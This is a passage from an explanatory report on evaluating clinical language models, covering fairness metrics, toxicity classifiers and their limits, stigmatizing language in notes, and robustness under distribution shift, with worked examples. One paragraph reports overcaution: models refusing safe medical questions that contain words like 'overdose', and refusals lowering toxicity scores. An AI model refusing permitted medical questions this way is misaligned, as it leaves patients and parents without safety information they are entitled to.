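These findings may be compatible. Omar's team tested many more labels, including income and housing, and asked about more discretionary decisions, such as whether to order a mental health assessment. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit that found harmful changes linked to homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history, but not to race, language or insurance. A buyer who tests only race and sex could therefore miss the labels that affect a model's answers most.

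A flip rate measures only changes in the final answer. Purkayastha and colleagues point out that a model can give the same answer and still add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, pain perception or likelihood of taking medicine, which may influence the clinician who reads them.

### Fair because the answer never changes

A sorter that calls every message routine misses every urgent message, but it perfectly satisfies three of the six definitions. Its selection rate is zero in every group, its error rates are the same across groups, and its flip rate is zero. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) warns that common fairness measures can reward models that are "fair only because they are clinically inert".

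They tested four small open-weight models on two yes-or-no questions drawn from hospital records: whether an emergency patient needs immediate intervention, and whether an inpatient should receive opioids. Each case had a neutral version and 12 versions that combined four races with three genders. Their fairness score compares the models' probabilities, so it can pick up shifts too small to change an answer. It combines five measures:

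- whether the average probability is higher for some groups than for others
- whether the probabilities vary more within some groups
- whether some groups' probabilities move further from those of the neutral version
- whether the overall distribution of a group's probabilities differs from the neutral one
- whether the shifts grow with the probability the model gives the neutral version

Each measure scores 1 if the differences are not statistically significant, and less if they are frequent and large. The overall score is the geometric mean of these scores, so one very low score lowers it sharply.

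In the triage test, half of the correct answers were "yes", so a model that always gave the same answer would be 50% accurate. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fairness before | Fairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLlama3-8B | 49.2% | 73.8% | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% | 74.2% | 0.690 | 0.628 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.3% | 73.2% | 0.916 | 0.675 |
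| BioMistral-7B | 51.2% | 73.7% | 0.474 | 0.720 |

(One of the paper's tables gives Mistral's initial fairness as 0.716, but two others give 0.916, which also matches its combined score.)

Before fine-tuning, Mistral had the best fairness score but was barely more accurate than a coin toss. Adappanavar and colleagues report that the untuned models often defaulted to a single answer. Fine-tuning made Mistral useful but lowered its fairness score, probably because its answers had begun to depend on the details of the case, including some they should have ignored. BioMistral's accuracy and fairness scores both rose with fine-tuning, so a loss of fairness isn't inevitable.

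The researchers combined accuracy and fairness into a harmonic mean, 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness), to guard against useless models. However, a model that always answered "yes" would still score 0.667, with a fairness of 1 and an accuracy of 0.5. None of the four untuned models scored higher than 0.660, although Qwen was right 63% of the time. A minimum accuracy would more reliably exclude a model that always answers "yes".

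Fairness scores also depended on how much patient information the prompt contained. When it gave only age and main complaint, triage scores dropped to between 0 and 0.33. Models may rely more on demographic details when they have little other information, which is a concern for patient messages of only a sentence or two.

### When a difference is medically justified

Counterfactual invariance assumes that the changed detail should not matter. Young and Matthews left 22 cases unpaired because sex clearly did matter in them, including complaints about pregnancy, the ovaries and the prostate, and had already excluded obstetric visits. But sex can also matter in less obvious cases. Sudden lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal and is impossible in most men. A model that gave her and a man with the same pain the same urgency would pass the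 invariance test, but could be giving worse advice than a model that treated them differently.

Age is clinically relevant even more often. Chest pain is usually more worrying at 70 than at 20, and a heart rate that is normal for a newborn would be alarming in an adult. A triage model should account for these differences, so a high flip rate for age is weak evidence of unfairness.

Heart attacks are a harder case. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalised with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die in hospital as men of the same age. The gap narrowed with age and was no longer significant after 74. If young women are at greater risk, a model could be justified in treating their symptoms as more urgent, but an invariance test would count this as bias. If they die more often partly because doctors recognise their heart attacks later, however, a model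 trained on those doctors' decisions could learn the same delay. The death rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The models in *EQUITRIAGE* did not follow the pattern of these deaths. Gemini's female-to-male ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, so its undertriage of women was concentrated among older patients. These ratios cover all complaints, not just heart attacks, but it is hard to see a general medical reason for the difference.

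A patient's race can be relevant before a diagnosis and irrelevant after it. Ancestry affects how likely someone is to have sickle cell disease, but once the notes say that a patient is having a sickle cell crisis, race shouldn't affect pain relief. Apparent medical reasons for considering race also need checking. Young and Matthews cite a study of white medical students and residents in which half held false beliefs about how Black and white people's bodies differ. The trainees with these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

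A clinic can handle this by having clinicians mark, before they see any model's answers, whether a change in sex or age should change the urgency of each test case. It can then calculate the flip rate on the cases where the answer should stay the same, and check separately whether the model changes its answer where it should. Where the clinicians disagree, comparing miss rates and calibration on real outcomes is more informative, because those measures allow the groups to differ in risk.

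### Small and overlapping groups

A model can, on average, treat women the same as men and Black patients the same as white patients, and still do badly for Black women. Researchers call the study of such combinations intersectional analysis. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) applied it to a conventional statistical model (not a language model) that predicts strokes. The largest gap in sensitivity was 1.8 points between races and 3.2 between men and women, but 9.4 among the four combinations of race and gender.

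The confidence intervals overlapped, and the gaps were similar to those expected if people had been assigned to groups at random. Dividing patients into more groups makes each group smaller and gives more pairs to compare, so the largest gap tends to grow even if the model treats everyone alike. DeepSeek's female-to-male ratio of 2.79 among Hispanic patients calls for the same caution because it probably rests on about 100 flips, too few to distinguish it from the overall ratio of 2.15.

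A model may also perform worse for groups that no one thought to check. Neher and Wolfson developed a method that finds such groups by repeatedly splitting patients on whatever characteristic best separates accurate risk estimates from inaccurate ones. On data from a heart attack trial, the method selected age, sex, blood pressure and heart failure severity. They warn that results for very small groups may not hold up in new data, and that unequal performance isn't necessarily unfair, because fairness also depends on how the hospital uses the model.

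Small groups can also make a model look fairer than it is. Roy and colleagues note that an audit may find no disparity because none exists or because the group is too small to reveal one. For sensitivity, the relevant sample size is the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not its total size. The mFARM score has this weakness because it assigns the maximum score whenever a difference isn't significant, and a smaller sample makes significance less likely. Expected calibration error has the opposite bias and tends to make small groups look worse.

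The invented clinic has only 20 urgent messages from non-native speakers, so each one changes the miss rate by five points. A's gap of 6 points would shrink to about 1 if A had caught one more of these messages. C missed 11 of the 20, or 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%. For the other 80 messages, C's miss rate was 30%, with an interval of about 21% to 41%. If C were equally good for both groups, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the clinic has good reason to suspect a problem with C but hasn't proved there is one.

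It can learn more from its data by comparing A and C message by message, since both sorted the same 20. If C missed all five messages that A missed and six others, a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If the two models missed mostly different messages, the evidence against C would be weaker.

Otherwise the clinic needs more cases. To estimate a miss rate near 50% to within 10 points, it would need about 96 urgent messages from non-native speakers. At 20 such messages per 1,000, its staff would have to label about 4,800 messages, or far fewer if they could pick out messages from non-native speakers and label only those.

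## Toxicity scores and their limits in medical text

Small samples are an even bigger problem in tests for toxicity, because language models rarely write anything abusive, hateful or demeaning.

### How researchers compute a score

People first label thousands of texts, usually online comments, as toxic or not. A developer trains a classifier on the labels, and the classifier then gives any new text a score from 0 to 1. To test a language model, researchers score its replies to a set of prompts and summarise the results in one of three ways:

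- the average score
- the share of replies above a threshold, such as 0.5
- the expected maximum, for which they sample several replies to each prompt, keep the highest score and average these over the prompts

Suppose a model gives four replies to each of two prompts, with toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.60 for the first and 0.03, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.08 for the second. The average score is 0.14, the share above 0.5 is 12.5%, and the expected maximum, which is the average of each prompt's highest score, is 0.40. Some results also depend on the number of replies sampled. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 4% with four replies and 22% with 25.

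### The classifiers, and the end of Perspective API

Many published toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Because this definition describes comments in a discussion, it fits medical text such as discharge summaries less well.

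The Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, users will get no direct help in moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that 61 used it to evaluate language models. The team also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with it.

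Perspective scores from different dates may not be comparable. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, the general evaluation framework. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 words, so it would have left most of a discharge summary unscored.

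The alternatives differ in who defines toxicity. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that take a written policy as input along with the text. A hospital could write its own policy, but the results would then depend on the wording. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them.

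### Most alarms are false when abuse is rare

Suppose a model writes 100,000 replies and 1 in 1,000 is abusive. A detector has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate.

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged replies are abusive, or about 4%. The detector flags 2.09% of all replies, about 20 times the true rate of abuse. If a second model were abusive twice as often, the detector would flag 2.18% of its replies. A researcher would need about 420,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

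At the same error rates, a toxicity classifier's flags are less reliable when toxic text is rarer. *An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection* (2026) reports a test on 4,000 online comments, 8% of them toxic. The classifier caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments (62%) and wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 harmless ones (3.2%), so about 62% of the comments it flagged were toxic. If only 1 text in 1,000 were toxic, about 2% of the texts it flagged would be.

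A high score from Perspective is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Jigsaw normalised the scores to a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one that a text in that dataset was toxic, the odds would be 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%, where only 1 text in 1,000 is toxic.

Suppose the invented clinic runs a classifier on 1,000 outputs from B and 1,000 from C, and it flags none. If a model's true flag rate is p, the chance of no flags in its 1,000 outputs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Each model's flag rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs. If the classifier catches only half of the abuse, the rate of abuse could be as high as 0.6%.

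The clinic can't use the toxicity score to choose between its candidates. A outputs only a label, so the measure doesn't apply to it. B answers in single words, so its clean result is almost meaningless. C's intermediate text is prose, but patients would not normally see it. Toxicity would become relevant if the clinic later used B or C to draft replies.

### Dangerous advice in polite language

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on harmful requests and replies, including 771 medical items. In one item, the user asks how to give a patient an intravenous nutrition solution as an enema, and the reply politely lists the steps. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores on the medical items. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is high only when both are high.

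| Classifier | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Perspective API | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 21.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| WildGuard | 81.0% | 62.8% |
| ExpGuard | 91.2% | 86.2% |

A classifier with no false alarms and an F1 of 2% catches only about 1% of the harmful replies. The first three tools look for abuse and similar content, so they unsurprisingly miss bad medical advice. A low toxicity score is therefore not evidence that a model's advice is safe.

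The exact figures are less certain than the contrast. GPT-4o wrote the harmful requests, and three other language models labeled them. Experts checked only the financial items, so no clinician confirmed that the medical ones were harmful. Choi and colleagues also trained their guard model, ExpGuard, on data from the same process, which probably gives it an advantage. None of these tools would help much with omissions, which made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice.

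### Stigmatizing language in notes

A clinical note can demean a patient without containing a rude word. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a paper on how such notes skew language models' decisions, distinguishes between wording that blames patients for their condition, casts doubt on what they report, and maligns their character. Examples in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* include "non-compliant", "poor historian" and "drug addict". A classifier trained on online comments would probably give "poor historian" a toxicity score near zero. Staff often copy old notes forward, so one such phrase can reach many clinicians. These phrases may also affect care. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites evidence that "substance abuser" provokes more negative attitudes in clinicians than "substance use disorder".

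Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, looked for stigmatizing language in AI-drafted notes. At outpatient clinics of the University of California, Irvine, two commercial products turned recorded visits into draft sections of a note, which clinicians then edited. The researchers searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections for 251 terms. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians added a term to 8.2% of the sections and removed one from 5.0%.

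Both percentages are almost certainly too high. "Control" and "believes" made up 52% of the matches in the drafts, and "failure" and "non-alcoholic" also counted as matches. In medical notes, these words often appear in neutral phrases such as "blood pressure control" or "heart failure". "Substance abuse" appeared only 41 times in the drafts and "drunk" 39 times. Word lists generally handle context poorly, and *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* gives the example of "abuse" in "substance abuse" and "domestic abuse".

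The comparison between drafts and final notes is more informative, because the study checked both against the same list. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they added "alcoholic" 90 times and removed it 26 times. A hospital worried about stigma in AI drafts should compare them with what its own staff write. But the study excluded 32,034 pairs with an empty final section, so the drafts that clinicians rejected completely might have been worse.

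Models also repeat the wording they are given. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review, describes a study in which models often wrote "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the user's text contained those words. Changing the prompt reduced this but didn't stop it. The records that models summarize will often contain such language. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found it in 43% to 59% of several types of hospital notes. A test should therefore include source notes with stigmatizing terms and check whether the model repeats them.

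### Dialect, identity and patients' own words

Toxicity classifiers also misjudge harmless text, and this affects some groups more than others. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the standard American English tweets. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless and used another model to identify the dialect, so differences in what people wrote could explain part of the gap.

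*Not Safe for All* (2026) has a better control, although it concerns filters for image generators. It compares the effect of rewriting the same prompts in different dialects with that of typos of a similar size. Typos hardly changed the filters' error rates, but dialect could change them substantially. Indian English had almost no effect, so departing from standard English isn't enough to cause the problem.

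The labels are part of the cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. Identity terms can also mislead classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues note that an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. They also note that Detoxify's documentation warns of high scores for swearing, whatever the writer's intent.

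A model could get a worse toxicity score for accurately quoting a patient who swears about the pain. Notes about sexual health, drug use or self-harm might also cause false alarms, but this is a guess. A clinic can check by running the toxicity classifier on a few hundred harmless notes on these subjects before using it to compare models.

### CLINIC: toxicity in 15 languages

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 18 tasks covering truthfulness, fairness, safety, robustness and privacy. GPT-4o wrote the 28,800 questions, split equally among 15 languages, using professionally translated health information, mostly from MedlinePlus, a US government website. Two doctors rated a sample of the questions, averaging 3.9 out of 5.

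The questions in the toxicity task encourage rude or mocking replies, such as harsh sarcasm about elderly obese patients. The scores therefore reflect how far a model goes along with a nasty request, which is very different from how often it would insult a patient in normal use. These are the scores for three models in eight of the languages:

| Language | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
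|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.036 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Japanese | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Spanish | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Swahili | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Vietnamese | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Nepali | 0.137 | 0.197 | 0.177 |
| Bengali | 0.168 | 0.210 | 0.189 |
| Somali | 0.230 | 0.221 | 0.199 |

Toxicity scores vary far more between languages than between models. GPT-4o mini's score is almost 13 times as high in Somali as in Japanese, while the largest gap between models for any language in the table is about twofold. GPT-4o mini has the lowest score of the three models in English but the highest in Somali.

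The paper gives two accounts of the toxicity scoring, so it is unclear what the numbers mean. According to the main text, Perspective API scored the replies, but according to an appendix, GPT-4o judged each reply as toxic or not. If GPT-4o was the scorer, 0.230 for Somali means that it judged 23% of the Somali replies toxic. If Perspective API was the scorer, 0.230 is an average of uncalibrated scores, and the benchmark includes six languages that are not on Perspective API's own list: Somali, Bengali, Nepali, Vietnamese, Swahili and Hausa.

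The differences between languages could also come from the scorer. *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective gave German text markedly higher scores than other languages, even when comparing translations of the same text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

In at least 13 of the 15 languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's toxicity score is 0.9 times Gemini 1.5 Flash's to three decimal places, and separate measurements would be very unlikely to give such a constant ratio. Ghosh and colleagues also place Gemini 2.5 Pro among the least toxic models and Gemini 1.5 Flash among the most toxic, although their scores differ by only about 10%. These results don't justify choosing one model over another. At most, they are a reason for a hospital to test a model in every language its patients use, with native speakers reading the replies.

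A model can get a better toxicity score by refusing to discuss sex, suicide or drugs, but then it can't tell a parent which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. In CLINIC's separate test of refusal, Ghosh and colleagues asked 13 models safe medical questions containing alarming words such as "kill" or "overdose". Ten of the models refused fewer than 5% of the questions in every group of languages. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 11% in the middle group (Bengali, Russian and Vietnamese), mainly because it refused 30% in Vietnamese.

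### A minimum requirement or part of the ranking?

There is a reasonable case for giving toxicity some weight in a ranking. One abusive reply could make a patient stop seeking help, and a pass mark ignores any differences between the models that pass. A more accurate model can also be more toxic. On a leaderboard in *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Cecchini, Nazir and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 did best on accuracy and robustness, but Llama 2 did best on toxicity.

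For most clinical uses, a minimum toxicity requirement seems better than giving toxicity a weight in the ranking. When abuse is rare, differences in flag rates mostly reflect false alarms, and a weighted ranking would trade those off against clinical errors. It could also favour a model that refuses difficult questions. With a requirement, staff can read the flagged replies before rejecting a model. For 3,000 replies and a 2% false positive rate, that means reading about 60. If they confirmed no abuse, the rate of abuse that the classifier can detect would probably be below 0.1%. They should also read some unflagged replies, since the classifier will miss some abuse. Toxicity should have a weight in the ranking only if this reading confirms a clear difference between models, which is most likely for a chatbot that talks to patients unsupervised.

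Stigmatizing language is a better candidate for the ranking when a model writes notes, because it is common enough to measure. If clinicians judged 10% of one model's notes and 15% of another's to be stigmatizing, about 700 notes from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

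## Robustness when patients, wording or hospitals change

A model's scores for accuracy, calibration, fairness and toxicity on one set of test cases may not apply to another. Suppose the invented clinic's three candidate models also sort 1,000 messages from a second hospital.

| Model | Accuracy, original clinic | Accuracy, second hospital | Relative drop | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
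| A (fine-tuned encoder) | 92% | 84% | 8.7% | 80 → 160 |
| B (prompted decoder) | 93% | 91% | 2.2% | 70 → 90 |
| C (reasoning decoder) | 94% | 92% | 2.1% | 60 → 80 |

The drops for B and C could be due to chance, but A's is far too large for that. The harm from A's 80 extra errors depends on their type. If one missed urgent message is as bad as ten false alarms, 80 more false alarms would raise A's weighted error total from 260 to 340, while 80 more missed messages would raise it to 1,060.

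### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of shift. Here x is the input and y is the correct answer.

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of inputs. For example, a specialist heart centre may see more patients with high levels of a blood marker for heart failure than a general hospital does.
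- Label shift is a change in p(y), the share of cases with each answer. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model built where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used where 20% do.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the chance of each answer for the same input. If a hospital treats patients earlier, fewer of those with a given set of vital signs will go on to deteriorate, an example from *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*.

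Real shifts often combine several of these changes. Fernández-Narro and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in a Boston hospital from records covering 2008 to 2019. The models performed worse when used across the hospital's switch to a new system of diagnosis codes, which has about 68,000 codes instead of 13,000.

The invented clinic can check whether label shift explains its results. In the original test, A caught 80% of urgent messages and wrongly flagged 6.7% of routine ones. If those rates stayed the same and 15% of the second hospital's messages were urgent instead of 10%, A's accuracy would be 91.3%. The same calculation gives 90.9% for B and 92.4% for C, close to their actual results. Label shift could explain the small drops in accuracy for B and C, but not A's drop to 84%.

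Model A might be misclassifying messages with abbreviations that were rare in its training data, which would be covariate shift. Or the second hospital's nurses might define "urgent" differently, which would be concept shift. Model A was trained on examples labelled with the first clinic's definition, so a new definition could reduce its accuracy more than that of B or C. To tell which shift is responsible, the first clinic's staff could relabel a sample of the second hospital's messages. If model A's labels matched theirs about 92% of the time, the different definition would be the likely cause.

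### Natural shifts and artificial perturbations

A natural shift is a change in the real data a model is tested on, because the data come from elsewhere or from a later period. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls these two kinds of shift setting drift and temporal drift. An artificial perturbation is a deliberate change to a test case, such as a typo, a paraphrase or an irrelevant detail. Changing a patient's demographic details is also a perturbation, but it mainly tests fairness. Natural shifts are more realistic but usually change many things at once. A perturbation can isolate one change, but the result is only meaningful if the clinical content stays the same.

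The simplest measure of robustness is performance on the shifted data. The relative drop compares it with the original performance:

relative drop = (original − shifted) / original

If each case has several versions, researchers can also calculate worst-case accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the model gets every version right. HELM's robustness scores work this way. The perturbation flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.

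Suppose a model sorts 90 of 100 messages correctly. After someone adds typos, it gets 8 of those 90 wrong but correctly sorts 6 that it had missed. Its accuracy falls to 88%, a relative drop of only 2.2%, but its flip rate is 8/90, or 8.9%, and its worst-case accuracy is 82%.

Worst-case accuracy can fall but not rise as researchers add versions of each test question, so scores from tests with different numbers of versions aren't comparable. It also depends on how hard researchers look for failures, as in the red-teaming study by Pan and colleagues. A model that always gives the same answer scores well on the perturbation flip rate, as it does on the counterfactual flip rate.

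### Why calibration can fail while accuracy holds

Suppose a model catches 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 10% of routine ones. Its accuracy is 90% no matter how common urgent messages are. But its flags are right 50% of the time if 10% of messages are urgent, and 69% of the time if 20% are. If the model gives every flagged message a 50% chance of being urgent, that estimate is well calibrated in the first case and 19 points too low in the second.

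If only the prevalence changes, from p to p′, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

When the share of urgent messages rises from 10% to 20%, the odds that a given message is urgent are multiplied by 2.25. A message rated at 9%, which is about the clinic's threshold for flagging, now has an 18% chance of being urgent. To keep the same policy without correcting the probabilities, the clinic would have to lower its threshold to about 4%. The model's ability to rank urgent messages above non-urgent ones stays the same.

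Conventional risk models show the same pattern over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would not have noticed that predicted risk had risen to almost three times actual mortality.

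Recalibrating a model once may not be enough. *MVC-Bench* (2026) compares seven calibration methods on medical models that take both images and text. The methods that worked best on the original data were often not the best on data from elsewhere.

Shifts can also break statistical guarantees like those of conformal prediction. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tests a rule intended to keep disagreement below 5% among the decisions it certifies. When the mix of "accept" and "reject" cases changed, the worst of eleven models had disagreement rates of 5.7% to 9.5%. With a separate guarantee for each class, the worst rate was 3.9%. Separate guarantees protect only against changes in this mix (label shift), because they require the cases within each class to stay similar.

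### Tests in other places and later years

Models that perform equally well on the original data can differ greatly on new data. In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on US death records from 2020 to identify the drugs involved, then tested the models on 3,335 records from 2023 and 2024, some from new counties. The table shows F1 averaged over the drug categories.

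| Model | 2020 records | 2023–24 records | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.992 | 0.723 | 27.1% |
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.998 | 0.966 | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.994 | 0.959 | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 0.984 | 0.968 | 1.6% |

BERT and BioClinicalBERT are both encoders, but BioClinicalBERT had extra training on hospital notes, which may explain its advantage. Most of its remaining errors were in the "others" category, where it often missed unfamiliar drug names.

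*Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* (Ma, Achiche and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops for models fine-tuned to detect, from patient messages, why people with HIV might miss doses and how serious the risk was. On messages from online forums and a community website, the best model's average F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.71 for reasons and from 0.79 to 0.57 for risk. The fine-tuned models still did better on these messages than GPT-4.1 and other general models. A buyer should therefore compare performance at the new site before comparing drops, though in the invented clinic example A does worse on both.

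Fine-tuned models don't always transfer badly. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports relative performance drops of 2.5% to 19.75% on a second set of Spanish records, with smaller drops for larger models. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, a small Llama model predicted readmissions in Boston better after fine-tuning on New York data than on Boston data, probably because New York had more labelled cases.

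An average can hide a failure on one important symptom. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports strong overall performance across sets of notes, but Llama 3.3 70B's sensitivity for suicidal ideation was 100% on one set and 80% on another.

### Emergency triage across years and hospitals

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested models that assign emergency patients to one of five urgency levels. They used two main sets of hospital records:

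- MIMIC comes from a Boston hospital. The models could learn from 10,000 patients seen in 2014–2016, and the test had 1,000 patients from 2017–2019, including some with incomplete records. The correct answers were the levels that nurses had assigned.
- KTAS uses the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale. The models could learn from 689 patients at one hospital, and the test had 580 patients from another. Experts had reviewed the correct answers afterwards.

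The table shows weighted kappa (agreement with the recorded level beyond chance), accuracy and undertriage. "Similar cases" means software found the 40 most similar past patients and put them in the prompt with their correct levels.

| Method | KTAS kappa | KTAS accuracy | KTAS undertriage | MIMIC kappa | MIMIC accuracy | MIMIC undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.339 | 45.4% | 42.5% | 0.348 | 58.6% | 23.7% |
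| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.113 | 35.1% | 57.0% | 0.408 | 59.3% | 22.8% |
| BioBERT (encoder) | 0.427 | 48.4% | 34.7% | 0.572 | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.599 | 52.0% | 12.8% | 0.562 | 56.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o, similar cases | 0.667 | 71.8% | 18.0% | 0.654 | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.621 | 64.9% | 13.3% | 0.595 | 63.7% | not reported |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 0.645 | 60.4% | 18.3% | 0.366 | 49.1% | 43.4% |

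Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than conventional ones. The language models had much higher kappas on KTAS, where the test patients came from a different hospital. But there is no way to tell how much the change of hospital or year mattered, because the study has no results for new patients from the training hospital and period. Lee and colleagues also don't report results separately for complete and incomplete records, so the effect of missing data is unknown.

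Other differences could explain much of the gap. Logistic regression and XGBoost couldn't use the text of the patient's complaint. The models that needed training also had far fewer examples in KTAS than in MIMIC. With 10,000 MIMIC examples, BioBERT was as accurate as GPT-4o was when given similar cases.

The KTAS results for GPT-4o with similar cases are also inconsistent. Its reported accuracy is 71.8%, but its undertriage rate of 18.0% and overtriage rate of 21.2% would leave 60.8% correct. If 60.8% is right, the fine-tuned Llama was more accurate.

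With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's errors went in opposite directions in the two datasets. It overtriaged 35.2% of KTAS patients and undertriaged 31.8% of MIMIC patients. Lee and colleagues note that triage rules differ between hospitals and that staff often learn them on the job, so a general model's training is unlikely to have covered them. Giving GPT-4o similar local cases raised kappa in both datasets. The invented clinic could try this with B, using labelled messages from the second hospital.

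To test seven models for bias, the researchers took 205 patients from the public part of MIMIC and varied the sex and race in each case across 12 combinations. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. Differences by race were statistically significant for five models, and differences by sex for three. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences. The paper states that white men had the lowest priority in all the models, but its table shows this for only three of the seven, one of them a tie.

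Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step narrowed the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men from 0.66 to 0.23 levels. But in Young and Matthews's triage test, step-by-step prompting greatly increased flips for most models. So a clinic can't assume that such a prompt will make its model fairer.

### Typos and changes of tone

Some small changes in wording can affect accuracy much more than others. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries. Using lower case, brand names or abbreviations changed its accuracy by −0.3 to +1.3 points, but a typo in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

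Tone can matter more. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on three questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote some cases to sound more emotional or uncertain, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version.

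GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original cases, at 91.7%, compared with 90.5% for the physicians. Emotional wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B was the least accurate model on the original cases, but none of the changes lowered its accuracy by more than 3.6 points.

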